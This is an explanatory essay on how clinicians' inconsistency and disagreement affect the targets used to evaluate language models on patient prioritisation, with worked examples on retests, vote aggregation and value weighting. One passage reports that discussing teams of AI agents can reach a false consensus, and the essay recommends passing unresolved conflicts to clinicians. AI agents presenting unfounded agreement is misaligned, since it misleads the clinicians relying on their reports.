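Idiosyncrasy is a tendency that a doctor would defend but colleagues don't share, and the only way to find it is to ask them. *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology* (Fahed, Darsaut and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 60 French neurologists said whether they would refer each of 41 stroke patients for thrombectomy, the removal of a clot through a catheter. One neurologist would have referred about 30% of the patients and another about 90%. The researchers deliberately included many borderline patients, so the range in everyday practice is probably narrower. Even so, a hospital that picked one of these neurologists as its target could end up with three times as many referrals as a hospital that picked another.

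### Do people repeat their own choices?

A retest gives people the same cases again after a gap, usually without telling them. In the retests closest in form to Kohane's task, members of the public decided who should get a kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to choose between two patients when only one kidney was available, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, which had 52 usable participants, six pairs came back twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

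Three of the six pairs had an obvious answer, and participants gave their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the three contested pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. These figures overstate consistency, because someone who tossed a coin every time would still score at least 50%. If a person picks their usual patient 86% of the time, two of their answers chosen at random will match only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

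Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice than over answers that matched it. They also wavered more on contested pairs when their other choices suggested that they valued the two patients almost equally. Boerstler and colleagues point out that some people may have been indifferent. That would excuse their inconsistency, but the choice would still matter to the two patients who need the kidney.

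Some changes in a person's answers may be improvements. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the kidney test with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time. Some relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others varied without a clear direction. In the qualitative study *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while reasoning about it, two of them when asked why a patient's dependents should count. In a retest, such a change would count as inconsistency, though the person might see it as the result of further thought.

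A developer who wants to follow considered changes and ignore random ones can't distinguish them by looking at the choices alone. When Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each participant's choices, the error rate was 5% to 16% higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. Predictions for the unstable group also got worse over time.

Studies of clinicians show similar inconsistency, although they mostly concern diagnosis. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) analysed two sets of images that specialists had read twice, several months apart. Among 102 radiologists, the typical one changed the diagnosis on 21% of mammograms, and among 13 physicians, the typical one did so on 13% of images of the lower spine. Follow-up research had established the correct diagnoses,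 so each change means that one of the two readings was wrong, which can't be assumed when a decision has no agreed right answer.

The radiologists and physicians were more likely to change their answer on images that had divided their colleagues, whether or not the majority was right. Litvinova and colleagues explain this with a model in which an expert notices only a sample of the clues in a case and goes with whichever answer most of them support. A second reading draws a new sample. If an expert has a probability *P* of reaching the correct diagnosis on any one reading, the chance that two readings differ is:

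2*P*(1 − *P*)

This gives 18% when *P* is 0.9 and 50% when *P* is 0.5. In their simplified model every expert has the same *P*, so the images that split a group evenly are also the ones on which each expert is most likely to change their answer.

Chandak and colleagues found almost no relation between how much a language model's answers varied on a case and how much 25 physicians disagreed about it (an average correlation of −0.005). When a doctor changes his mind, that is some sign that a case is contested, but a model may give the same answer ten times to a question on which doctors are evenly split. The 25 physicians answered each case only once, so we don't know how often they would have given the same answer again.

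There is less evidence on treatment choices. *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* compared obstetricians' answers to written cases with the treatment in the patients' records. Options ranged from a drug to hysterectomy. The final choice matched the record in 49 of 60 cases (82%, κ = 0.75) when the obstetrician had treated the patient, and in 29 of 60 (48%, κ = 0.30) when another obstetrician had. Some doctors may have recognised their own patients, which would inflate the first figure. Still, the gap suggests that an expert would repeat many choices that colleagues would not make.

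Other studies retested triage itself. In *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana*, senior medical students and junior doctors gave a written case the same urgency level 74% of the time, and a level within one step 97% of the time. Ten nurses in Saudi Arabia were more consistent in *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, with a κ of 0.87 between their first and second answers. Both groups used a written triage scale, which Kohane didn't have for his 200 pairs, so the studies don't show how well an experienced doctor would repeat choices made without one.

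Ashton (2000) reviewed research on whether professionals in medicine, weather forecasting and business make the same judgement when given the same case again, and concluded that knowledge of the subject was "quite meager". Twenty years later, Fahed and colleagues were still arguing that researchers should test treatment decisions in the same way as diagnostic tests. They suggest showing clinicians a mix of clear and borderline cases, then asking about the same cases again later.

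### How a retest limits concordance

We can't expect a model to match a doctor's choices perfectly if the doctor couldn't reproduce them. Suppose a doctor judges 200 pairs twice and gives the same answer both times on 80% of them, which is a κ of 0.6 if the answers split evenly between the two options. The best score we could expect from a model against the first set of answers depends on why the doctor's answers changed.

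The doctor might have a settled answer to every pair but each time slip at random on a small fraction *e* of them. The two lists would then match on any given pair with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*², which equals 0.8 when *e* is about 0.11. A model that always gave the settled answer would match the first list on 89% of the pairs, a κ of about 0.77.

Alternatively, the doctor might be certain about 60% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 40%. The two lists would again match on 80% of the pairs, but now no model could expect to match the first list on more than 80%, which corresponds to a κ of 0.6. A model that scored 0.6 might therefore be as close to the doctor as possible, or it might still have room to improve. To find out, an evaluator would have to see which answers changed, and preferably ask the doctor about those pairs several more times.

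Kohane reports no retest of his own choices, but this matters little for the overall scores. If a κ of 0.17 were the highest any model could achieve, he would have repeated fewer than 60% of his answers on a retest, and the clinicians in the retest studies did much better than that. So the models really did choose differently from him. The missing retest matters more for the hard pairs. If his choices on those were close to random, even a perfect copy of his judgement would have scored near zero, and we could infer very little about the models from their low scores.

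A retest also can't expose a loop like the one among Ana, Ben and Carla, because a doctor could repeat it every time. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend counting such loops with the coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − (number of loops) / (largest possible number of loops)

A judge with no loops scores 1. The measure needs no ground truth, but it needs groups of three patients in which the judge has compared every pair. Kohane's 200 pairs almost certainly contain no such group, because he drew them from 1.6 million possible pairs. With nearly the same effort, he could have compared all 190 pairs of 20 patients. That would have given 1,140 groups of three to check, of which at most 330 could be loops, so a doctor with 33 loops would score 0.9. A doctor who guessed every time would score about 0.14 on average.

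Answers without loops aren't necessarily repeatable either. Someone who ranked the 20 patients at random and answered every question from that ranking would have no loops, but would give different answers next time with a new random ranking. Pokharel and colleagues had three models, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, set priorities for homelessness services and for emergency patients. Llama always had the highest ζ, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs. An evaluator would therefore have chosen Llama by ζ alone but Qwen by repeatability alone.

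### A formula fitted to the judge

One way to reduce noise in an expert's judgements is to fit a simple model to the expert's past answers. Lewis Goldberg (1970) and Robyn Dawes (1979) found that such a model can predict outcomes better than the expert does.

Such a model estimates how much weight a person gives to each piece of information. Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues (2008), in *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement*, reviewed medical studies that work out these weights from clinicians' answers to structured written cases. Boerstler and colleagues did the same for each of their kidney participants. With just two features, their formula would be:

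log(P(A) / P(B)) = β₁(years gained by A − years gained by B) + β₂(years waited by A − years waited by B)

P(A) is the probability that the participant gives patient A the kidney, and each β is the weight that the participant's choices imply.

A formula that copies an expert's judgement can be more accurate than the expert. Suppose a doctor predicts which of two patients will be admitted to hospital first. Her usual way of weighing the facts gives the right answer for 75% of pairs, but on a random 10% of pairs she is tired or distracted and gives the opposite of her usual answer. She is right on 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70% of pairs. A formula that captured her usual weights exactly would be right on 75%, because it would apply them in the same way every time.

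The formula still keeps her biases, and it helps only if her departures from her usual weights are mostly slips. If she departs from them because a patient looks grey and breathless, and the formula has no information about that, removing the departures makes the predictions worse. A simple weighted sum also gives a year of age the same weight whatever else is in the record, although one of the main reasons for asking a doctor was to judge how such facts interact.

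Hospital records can show whether the doctor or the formula predicted admissions better, but no record shows who should have had tomorrow's appointment. If the doctor's list is the target, she scores 100% by definition, and every difference between her and the formula counts as the formula's mistake, even where the formula has corrected one of her slips. Goldberg's and Dawes's finding therefore doesn't show that a formula fitted to Kohane's choices would make a better target than the choices themselves.

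Asking the doctor to judge the same pairs again could provide part of the missing check. If she slips on a random 10% of pairs each time, her first answers will match her second answers on 82% of pairs, while a formula that captured her usual weights would match the second answers on 90%. If a formula predicts her second answers better than her first answers do, it is closer to her settled view than those first answers are. The retest would not show whether a clinic ought to follow that view.

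The doctor's settled view may also change. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session of a person's choices, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a fixed rule, the models agreed on 88.6% of pairs, so imperfect fitting explains only part of the disagreement between models of the same person.

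## What should be done when experts disagree?

Retesting one doctor shows how much that doctor's choices vary, but not how many colleagues would have chosen differently. A developer can learn this by asking five clinicians instead of one, but will then have five lists of choices that don't match. How the developer should use those lists depends on why the clinicians disagree.

Doctors may disagree for several reasons about which of the two men should get tomorrow's appointment. One doctor may have misread a test result or be following a personal habit. The doctors may be guessing at something the record leaves out, such as whether the 72-year-old is already seeing a diabetes specialist next week. Or they may differ on how to weigh urgency against the years of life a patient could gain.

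An adjudicator can correct the error, and whoever writes the cases can add the missing fact. The habit should stop counting once the doctor no longer endorses it. A difference in values remains after these steps, so anyone who combines the five lists into one is deciding whose values prevail.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for clinicians who check AI-written notes. A note either kept an emergency instruction or lost it, so disagreement about that points to a mistake. But clinicians can have good reasons to disagree about whether a note is complete enough, and the paper recommends keeping that disagreement as information. It also cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts. They reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were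 meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments were used as the reference.

### Why physicians disagreed in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark for how language models handle health conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians had made for the benchmark, each on whether a reply met a particular criterion. The judgements covered 29,511 reply-criterion pairs and 34 criteria, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

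A statistical model divided the variance in these marks among three sources:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician (some mark more leniently than others) | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion (some are harder to meet) | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else, at the level of the case | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The 81.8% is a share of the variance in the marks, not of the disagreement. Because the model had no separate term for the case, that share includes differences between good and bad replies that every physician could see. A rough calculation separates those differences from disagreement. Two physicians marking the same case disagreed about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no marks the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11. Subtracting 0.004 for leniency leaves about 0.106, which is 72% of the 0.1477. The other 28% comes from differences between cases on which physicians agreed.

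Borgohain and Mariathas also modelled the disagreement and found little that predicted it. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, and no two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably. A model that used the meaning of the full text did no better than chance at predicting which cases would split the physicians.

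The clearest lead came from tags that physicians gave the conversations in a separate exercise. The tags distinguish uncertainty that more information could reduce, such as missing context or an ambiguous question, from genuine medical ambiguity.

| Tag | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
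| Some reducible uncertainty | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Reducible uncertainty more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while medical ambiguity alone had no detectable association with it. The tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest has no known cause. No physician marked the same case twice, so lasting differences between physicians can't be distinguished from occasional slips. In addition, 94% of the cases had marks from only two physicians.

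These results don't show that conflicts of value are rare or harmless. Medical ambiguity means that medicine has no settled answer, and two physicians who agree on that may both approve a reply that states the uncertainty, even if they would treat the patient differently. The physicians were also marking replies, not choosing between patients, and none of the tags recorded whether a case involved a conflict of values. Testing for such conflicts would require cases built around them, like the 50 dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues gave to their physician panel.

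The HealthBench results support adding missing facts before treating a disagreement as a conflict of values. Kohane described each patient in a few lines, so some of his disagreement with the models may have come from different guesses about the missing details. If two doctors still disagree after reading a fuller record, a difference in values becomes a more likely explanation.

### Five doctors vote on six pairs

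Suppose five doctors, A to E, each judge six pairs of patients. In pair 6, patient 1 is the 58-year-old and patient 2 is the 72-year-old. The votes are invented, and the last four columns show the target each method of combining the votes would produce.

| Pair | A | B | C | D | E | Majority | Discussion | Weighted by reliability | Distribution (patient 1 / patient 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
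| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% / 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20% / 80% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% / 20% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20% / 80% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% / 40% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No agreement | 1 | 40% / 60% |

**Majority vote** is simple, and it corrects one doctor's mistake as long as most of the others get the case right. But it treats pair 6, which split the doctors three to two, the same as pair 1, on which they all agreed. A model that sided with the two doctors who chose the 58-year-old in pair 6 would lose as many marks as one that got pair 1 wrong.

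A stricter voting rule can shift the combined verdict towards one kind of judge. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) combined four AI judges' verdicts on whether medical replies were appropriate, then compared the results with the verdicts of a stricter and a more lenient clinician. When approval required all four judges instead of two, agreement (κ) with the stricter clinician rose from 0.30 to 0.56, while agreement with the more lenient one rose only from 0.35 to 0.38. The intervals around these figures are wide. The stricter clinician still rejected about a quarter of the replies that all four judges approved.

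**Discussion** is the only method whose result can't be calculated from the votes, so the table assumes a result. Doctor C admits to misreading a blood test in pair 2 and changes her vote, and similar corrections settle pairs 3 to 5. In pair 6, everyone has the facts right and nobody changes their vote, which is useful because it shows that the disagreement there involves more than a mistake. But if the chair insisted on a single answer, C, D and E might give way to a senior colleague, and the record would show five doctors in agreement.

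*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes how teams of AI agents that discuss a case can reach a false consensus. It recommends counting a later opinion as support only if the agent went back to the source material and added something, and passing unresolved conflicts to clinicians. The same precautions seem sensible for a panel of doctors, although evidence from AI agents doesn't tell us how often human panels reach a false consensus. A panel can at least record each member's vote before and after the discussion.

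**Weighting by reliability** gives more influence to judges who seem to make fewer errors. The classic method dates from 1979, when, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts, Dawid and Skene set out to estimate patients' "true response" from recorded answers. The method assumes that every case has a true answer that nobody can see. It estimates those answers and the judges' error rates together, by repeating two steps that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out as formulas:

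1. Use the current estimate of each judge's accuracy to work out how probable each answer is.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate each judge's accuracy again.

With two options, the method usually gives each judge a separate accuracy for each, as *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) did for computer models that detect seizures. Which patient is "patient 1" is arbitrary here, so one accuracy *a* per doctor is enough. If both answers are equally likely at the start, the odds that patient 1 is the right choice are:

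odds = (product of *a*/(1 − *a*) for doctors who chose patient 1) / (product of *a*/(1 − *a*) for doctors who chose patient 2)

The calculation can start by treating the majority answers as true. A, B and D match the majority on five of the six pairs, so their odds of being right are 5 to 1. C and E match it on four, which gives 2 to 1. For pair 6:

odds = (5 × 5) / (2 × 5 × 2) = 25/20 = 1.25

Patient 1 now has a 56% chance of being the "true" answer, although three of the five doctors chose patient 2. With the new probabilities, the estimated accuracy of A and B rises to 91%, while D's falls to 74% and C's and E's fall to 57%. In the next round, the odds favor patient 1 by about 20 to 1. If the steps continue, A and B end up with an estimated accuracy of 100%, and C and E with 50%, which gives their choices no more influence than a coin toss.

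This correction would be reasonable if C and E were careless, but the votes would look exactly the same if A and B both favoured patients with more years to gain and the others sometimes disagreed on principle. The method doesn't allow for a careful doctor who holds a different view, so it counts every such difference as an error. Six pairs are also far too few to estimate anyone's accuracy. A later variant called GLAD also estimates each case's difficulty, but it still assumes that every case has a right answer.

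The method also assumes that, given the true answer, the judges err independently of one another, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls its key assumption. If A trained B, they may agree because they share a habit, and the calculation would wrongly count their agreement as independent confirmation.

Without such an assumption, agreement is very weak evidence of who is right. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for testing medical AI against real treatment outcomes, illustrates this with 5,105 examples that GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each marked yes or no. All three agreed on 66.2% of them. Depending on the true answers, GPT-4.1 could be 100% accurate and the clinicians 78.5%, or the clinicians could be about 88% accurate and GPT-4.1 only 66.2%.

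**Keeping the whole distribution** of doctors' choices avoids a false verdict on pair 6. An evaluator can then see whether a model sided with a minority of doctors or made a choice that no doctor would make, a distinction that Borgohain and Mariathas want benchmarks to preserve. This approach would also suit dermatology, where a photograph of a rash may fit more than one diagnosis.

Five votes give only a rough distribution, however. A three-to-two split is compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of all such doctors preferring the 72-year-old. The clinic would also need a retest to learn whether three doctors firmly oppose the other two or all five are wavering. It still has only one appointment, and the distribution doesn't determine whether it should follow the majority, hold a lottery with the same odds or let a named doctor choose between the two patients.

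### Eleven consultants and their classifiers

An experiment in intensive care shows how much the method of combining experts' judgments can matter when there is an outcome to check them against. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used ratings from 11 consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each rated the same 60 hourly records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), based on two drug doses and four measurements such as heart rate. Their agreement was only fair (Fleiss' κ, which handles more than two raters, was 0.383).

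The researchers trained one classifier on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 on records from a hospital in Switzerland. Half of the 2,600 records came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died there. The classifiers' average pairwise κ was 0.255. They agreed less about patients about to leave (Fleiss' κ = 0.174) than about those about to die (0.267), so the choice of consultant would have mattered more for discharges.

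Some of the differences between consultants looked like settled habits. Consultants 2 and 8 labelled consistently enough for a classifier to learn their rules well, but consultant 2 gave the middle rating to 2 of the 60 records and consultant 8 gave it to 22. Their classifiers agreed at a κ of only 0.27.

Sylolypavan and colleagues then compared ways of producing a single classifier. They counted an A as a prediction of discharge and an E as a prediction of death, and scored any label in between as wrong. A classifier trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants got 25.4% of the records right. One trained on the majority vote of only the most "learnable" consultants, those whose labels a classifier could reproduce best, got 43.8% right, better than almost all the classifiers trained on a single consultant's labels.

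This is good evidence that a majority of all experts doesn't always give the best labels, but weaker evidence for selecting experts by how learnable their ratings are. A model could perfectly learn the ratings of a consultant who rated every patient C, but those ratings would be useless. A consultant whose rule involves subtle interactions may be hard to learn from 60 examples. The scoring also favoured consultants who used the extreme ratings. When the researchers used five hours of data per patient and a less extreme cut-off, the selected group did only slightly better than the full group.

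The researchers also doubted that a hospital can always rely on a "super expert", a senior colleague whose view settles disputes. The data were anonymous, so they couldn't identify the senior consultants. Instead, they checked whether the consultants whose judgments were easiest to learn also produced the best classifiers on the Swiss records, and found only a moderate correlation (0.51). This doesn't show whether the most experienced consultant would have done better.

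Tomorrow's appointment has no outcome like discharge or death to judge decisions against. A target built only from the doctors whose decisions are easiest for a model to learn would therefore be more consistent, but there would be no way to show that it was better.

### When a doctor would accept either patient

All these methods start from votes for one patient or the other, which don't show whether a doctor would accept either choice. Suppose that in pair 6, A and B would accept only the 58-year-old and E only the 72-year-old, while C and D think either choice is reasonable but marked the 72-year-old because the form required an answer. The 72-year-old wins the forced vote three to two. If each doctor could mark every acceptable choice, four would accept the 58-year-old and three the 72-year-old.

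In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues (2025) study this problem in tests of language models that grade other models' output. They call the answers a judge finds reasonable a response set. They prove that when judges must pick one answer, their votes reveal the distribution of response sets only if the instructions tell them what to do when more than one answer seems right. Otherwise, infinitely many distributions fit the same votes.

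Their experiments covered 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a text was fluent, toxic or factually consistent. None of the named tasks is medical. They asked language models for both forced answers and response sets. The models differed widely in how they chose when they accepted two answers. On one fluency task, a model that marked a text "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent" between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model.

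The human raters had been forced to pick a single answer, so the researchers simulated a range of possible response sets, meaning all the answers each rater might have accepted. Choosing a grading model by its agreement with the forced answers could lead to one that performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. That figure is a worst case and depends partly on the simulation, but a model can clearly lose marks for an answer the rater would also have accepted.

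The simplest remedy is a tie option with a clear instruction to use it whenever both choices are reasonable. Kohane ruled out ties, so we can't tell from his 200 answers how many of the hard pairs he considered toss-ups. A developer who already has forced answers can go back to the judges with a small sample and ask them to mark every choice they consider reasonable. In the experiments, 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to recover most of what the forced answers had hidden. Marking every reasonable choice takes judges more effort. Some doctors might also use the tie option to avoid hard choices, so it helps to ask them for a reason.

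### From pairs to a queue

Even firm, error-free votes can fail to produce a ranking once there is a third patient. Suppose three doctors rank Ana, Ben and Carla, each using a different criterion.

| Doctor's main concern | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Ana | Ben | Carla |
| Years to gain | Ben | Carla | Ana |
| Avoiding a hospital stay | Carla | Ana | Ben |

Two of the three doctors put Ana ahead of Ben, two put Ben ahead of Carla, and two put Carla ahead of Ana. The majority preference is circular even though each doctor's ranking is consistent. If the clinic votes on two patients first and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the patient.

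Loops like this needn't be common. If each doctor picked one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (about 6%) would produce a loop. But a developer who builds a target from majority votes on separate pairs could include loops without noticing.

No voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that when two or more voters rank at least three options, no method of combining their rankings into a group ranking can meet all four conditions below, even if the group ranking may include ties.

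| Condition | What it requires | How a hospital could give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted rankings | The method works whatever rankings the doctors submit | Rely on the doctors' rankings having something in common |
| Unanimity | If every doctor puts Ana ahead of Ben, the group does too | Follow a fixed rule, whatever the doctors prefer |
| Independence | The group's order of Ana and Ben depends only on how each doctor orders those two | Award points for each place in a ranking |
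| No dictator | No single doctor's preferences always prevail | Appoint one doctor to decide |

If a clinic has one free appointment and two patients who could take it, majority voting meets all four conditions, so the theorem doesn't apply. With ten patients waiting, the clinic has to give up at least one of the conditions.

Appointing one doctor, as Kohane's study did, avoids loops between doctors but has the drawbacks of relying on any single expert. A fixed rule such as a severity score is predictable, but it may put Ben first when every doctor who has read the records would see Ana first.

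A less obvious problem with awarding points by rank is that removing one patient can change the order of the others. Suppose three doctors rank Ana, Ben, Carla and two rank Ben, Carla, Ana. First place earns two points and second place earns one. Ben gets seven points, Ana six and Carla two, so Ben goes first. If Carla then cancels, Ana goes first, because three of the five doctors prefer her to Ben. Ben could fairly object, since nothing about him or Ana has changed.

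Relying on similar rankings works if the doctors all judge the patients on a single scale, such as age. Suppose each doctor prefers some age and ranks patients lower the further they are from it on either side. If the number of doctors is odd, majority voting then gives a ranking. With three patients, no doctor would rank the middle one last, whereas Ana, Ben and Carla each come last on somebody's list. A hospital can't order doctors to think this way, but discussion may lead them to agree on which consideration matters most.

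A hospital could also accept the loop and draw lots among the three patients in it. It would no longer require the doctors' votes to always produce a ranking, and it would treat the patients equally when majority voting gives no reason to prefer one.

Arrow's theorem covers only methods that use rankings, so the remaining option is to ask the doctors for more than a ranking. Each doctor could score every patient from 0 to 100, and the clinic could see patients in order of their average score. The order would have no loops, and Carla's cancellation wouldn't change the order of Ana and Ben as long as the doctors kept the same scores. But a doctor who uses the whole scale would have more influence than one who scores everyone between 40 and 60. To make the scores comparable, the hospital would have to define what a point stands for, such as a given gain in life expectancy, and that definition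 would settle part of the dispute about values.

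## Should the target be a set of decisions or a weighting of values?

In the studies so far where doctors supplied the target, it was a set of choices. A hospital could instead state how much each value should count, for instance that urgency matters twice as much as the years of life a patient stands to gain, and expect the right choices to follow. Matching doctors' choices can produce a different system from matching their weights, even when the doctors are the same.

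Decisions are easier to collect than value weightings. A doctor can choose between two patients without naming the values behind the choice, and an evaluator can compare a model's answers with the doctor's using only the agreement statistic κ. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) calls for an international effort to collect both the decisions clinicians make and the ones they think they should make.

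But a list of decisions settles only the cases on it. For any other case a model has to generalise, and the examples usually fit more than one rule. Suppose a doctor put the more urgent patient first in 20 example pairs, and that patient was also the older one every time. A model that had learned "older first" would match the doctor on all 20. Its mistake would be visible only in a case where the more urgent patient was younger.

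### Right choices for the wrong reasons

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for this kind of mistake. In its example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that learned from those choices might recommend only family doctors, and so steer the patient away from a specialist who explains things well.

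In the experiment, a model was given 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. The option the user chose always served a value, such as avoiding harm, and had a superficial feature, such as formal language. The researchers then separated the two by asking the model to predict whether the user would pick an option that avoided harm in informal language or one that served a different value in formal language.

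On average, nine models followed the value 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the figure, but it stayed below 50%.

The examples fitted both explanations equally well, so a model that generalized from the formal language was still consistent with them. Ashkinaze and colleagues treat the value as the right thing to learn because people care about it on reflection, and most of their test questions were not about medicine. Still, the result is a good reason not to trust a high κ on a small set of similar cases. A developer can reduce the risk by including pairs in which the younger patient is the urgent one, so that "older first" no longer matches the target.

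### What a weighting needs

A weighting of values can cover new cases from the start, but only if someone can say how well each option serves each value. Justice is as ambiguous as "worst-off first". Two nurses could both give justice half the weight in every triage decision and still disagree about which of the two men it favours.

A fixed weighting also doesn't account for how the facts of a case interact, because it is a simple weighted sum. For example, most doctors would give a patient's refusal of treatment less weight if the patient was too confused to understand it.

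Some researchers describe the values in words instead of numbers. *CLASH* (2025) contains 345 high-stakes dilemmas and 3,795 descriptions of people with different values, or 11 per dilemma. It asks language models to judge each dilemma from those people's points of view. Nobody has to decide what "40% autonomy" means, but a model still has to work out what a person with the described values would choose.

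### Fifty dilemmas with two defensible answers

ValuePrism, the set of dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues gave to 12 language models and 25 physicians, also comes with a method for working backwards from choices to weights. It uses four principles that are standard in medical ethics:

- **Autonomy:** respecting the patient's own informed decisions
- **Beneficence:** acting for the patient's good
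- **Nonmaleficence:** avoiding foreseeable harm to the patient
- **Justice:** treating people fairly, including in how benefits and resources are shared

One of the 50 cases concerns a baby born at 25 weeks with severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. Intensive care could keep her alive, but she might have a serious lifelong disability. Her parents want treatment to continue, while several clinicians think it has become disproportionate. The physician must choose between placing a central line to continue intensive care and removing the breathing tube to provide comfort care. Hospital policy and state law allow either.

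GPT-5.2, one of the models being tested, drafted the cases from patient cases in the medical literature. Physicians reviewed 110 of the 287 drafts that passed automated checks. They rejected 60, often because the choice depended more on clinical evidence than on values or because the dilemma was contrived. They edited 24 of the 50 they kept.

Chandak and colleagues tagged each option as promoting, violating or neutral toward each of four values. Each case had two options, so it received eight tags, for 400 in all. Every case had to involve at least two values and a real trade-off between the options.

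The 25 US-based physicians didn't see the tags. The 12 models, each from a different company, gave their ten answers per case in January 2026.

### From choices to weights

The attribution method assumes that people and models choose as if they were adding up the values on each side:

1. Score each tag as +1 (promotes), 0 (neutral) or −1 (violates).
2. For each value, subtract the second option's score from the first option's. This gives a difference Δ between −2 and +2.
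3. Find the four weights *w* that best fit all the decision-maker's choices, using the formula:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*(A)Δ(A) + *w*(B)Δ(B) + *w*(N)Δ(N) + *w*(J)Δ(J)

Here *p* is the probability of choosing the first option, and the letters stand for the four values. The left-hand side is the log-odds of that choice, which is zero when both options are equally likely.

4. Turn the weights into shares that add up to 100%:

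share of value *v* = exp(*w*(*v*) / 0.262) / (sum of exp(*w* / 0.262) over all four values)

Chandak and colleagues found the constant 0.262 by simulating 500 decision-makers with known weights and checking which constant best recovered those weights. The four shares are the decision-maker's value profile.

In one case, the decision is whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will (a hold). Beneficence and nonmaleficence favour one option, and autonomy and justice favour the other. The exact tags and weights below are illustrative, with the hold as the option that protects the patient.

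| Value | Hold | Release | Δ | Weight | Weight × Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Violates (−1) | Promotes (+1) | −2 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Beneficence | Promotes (+1) | Neutral (0) | +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Nonmaleficence | Promotes (+1) | Violates (−1) | +2 | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| Justice | Violates (−1) | Neutral (0) | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | | | −0.3 |

Log-odds of −0.3 mean a 43% chance of choosing the hold. The weights give a profile of 45% autonomy, 31% beneficence, 14% nonmaleficence and 10% justice, close to the physician panel's.

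Suppose another decision-maker, with the same facts and the same tags, has weights of 0.1 for autonomy, 0.7 for beneficence and 0.3 each for nonmaleficence and justice. The total becomes +0.8, the chance of choosing the hold rises to 69%, and autonomy's share of the profile falls to 7%.

The profile also depends on how firmly someone applies their weights. Doubling all of the first decision-maker's weights would leave the same option ahead in every case, but by a wider margin, and would raise autonomy's share from 45% to 62%. Two people who favor the same option in every case can therefore have different profiles just because one wavers more.

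### How the physicians and models compared

The physicians often disagreed. Their Fleiss' κ was 0.244, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of the votes. Each model's answers to the same case hardly varied. Chandak and colleagues measured this with decision entropy, which is 0 if a model's ten answers to a case are all the same and 1 if they split evenly. For 11 of the 12 models, the median across the cases was 0.

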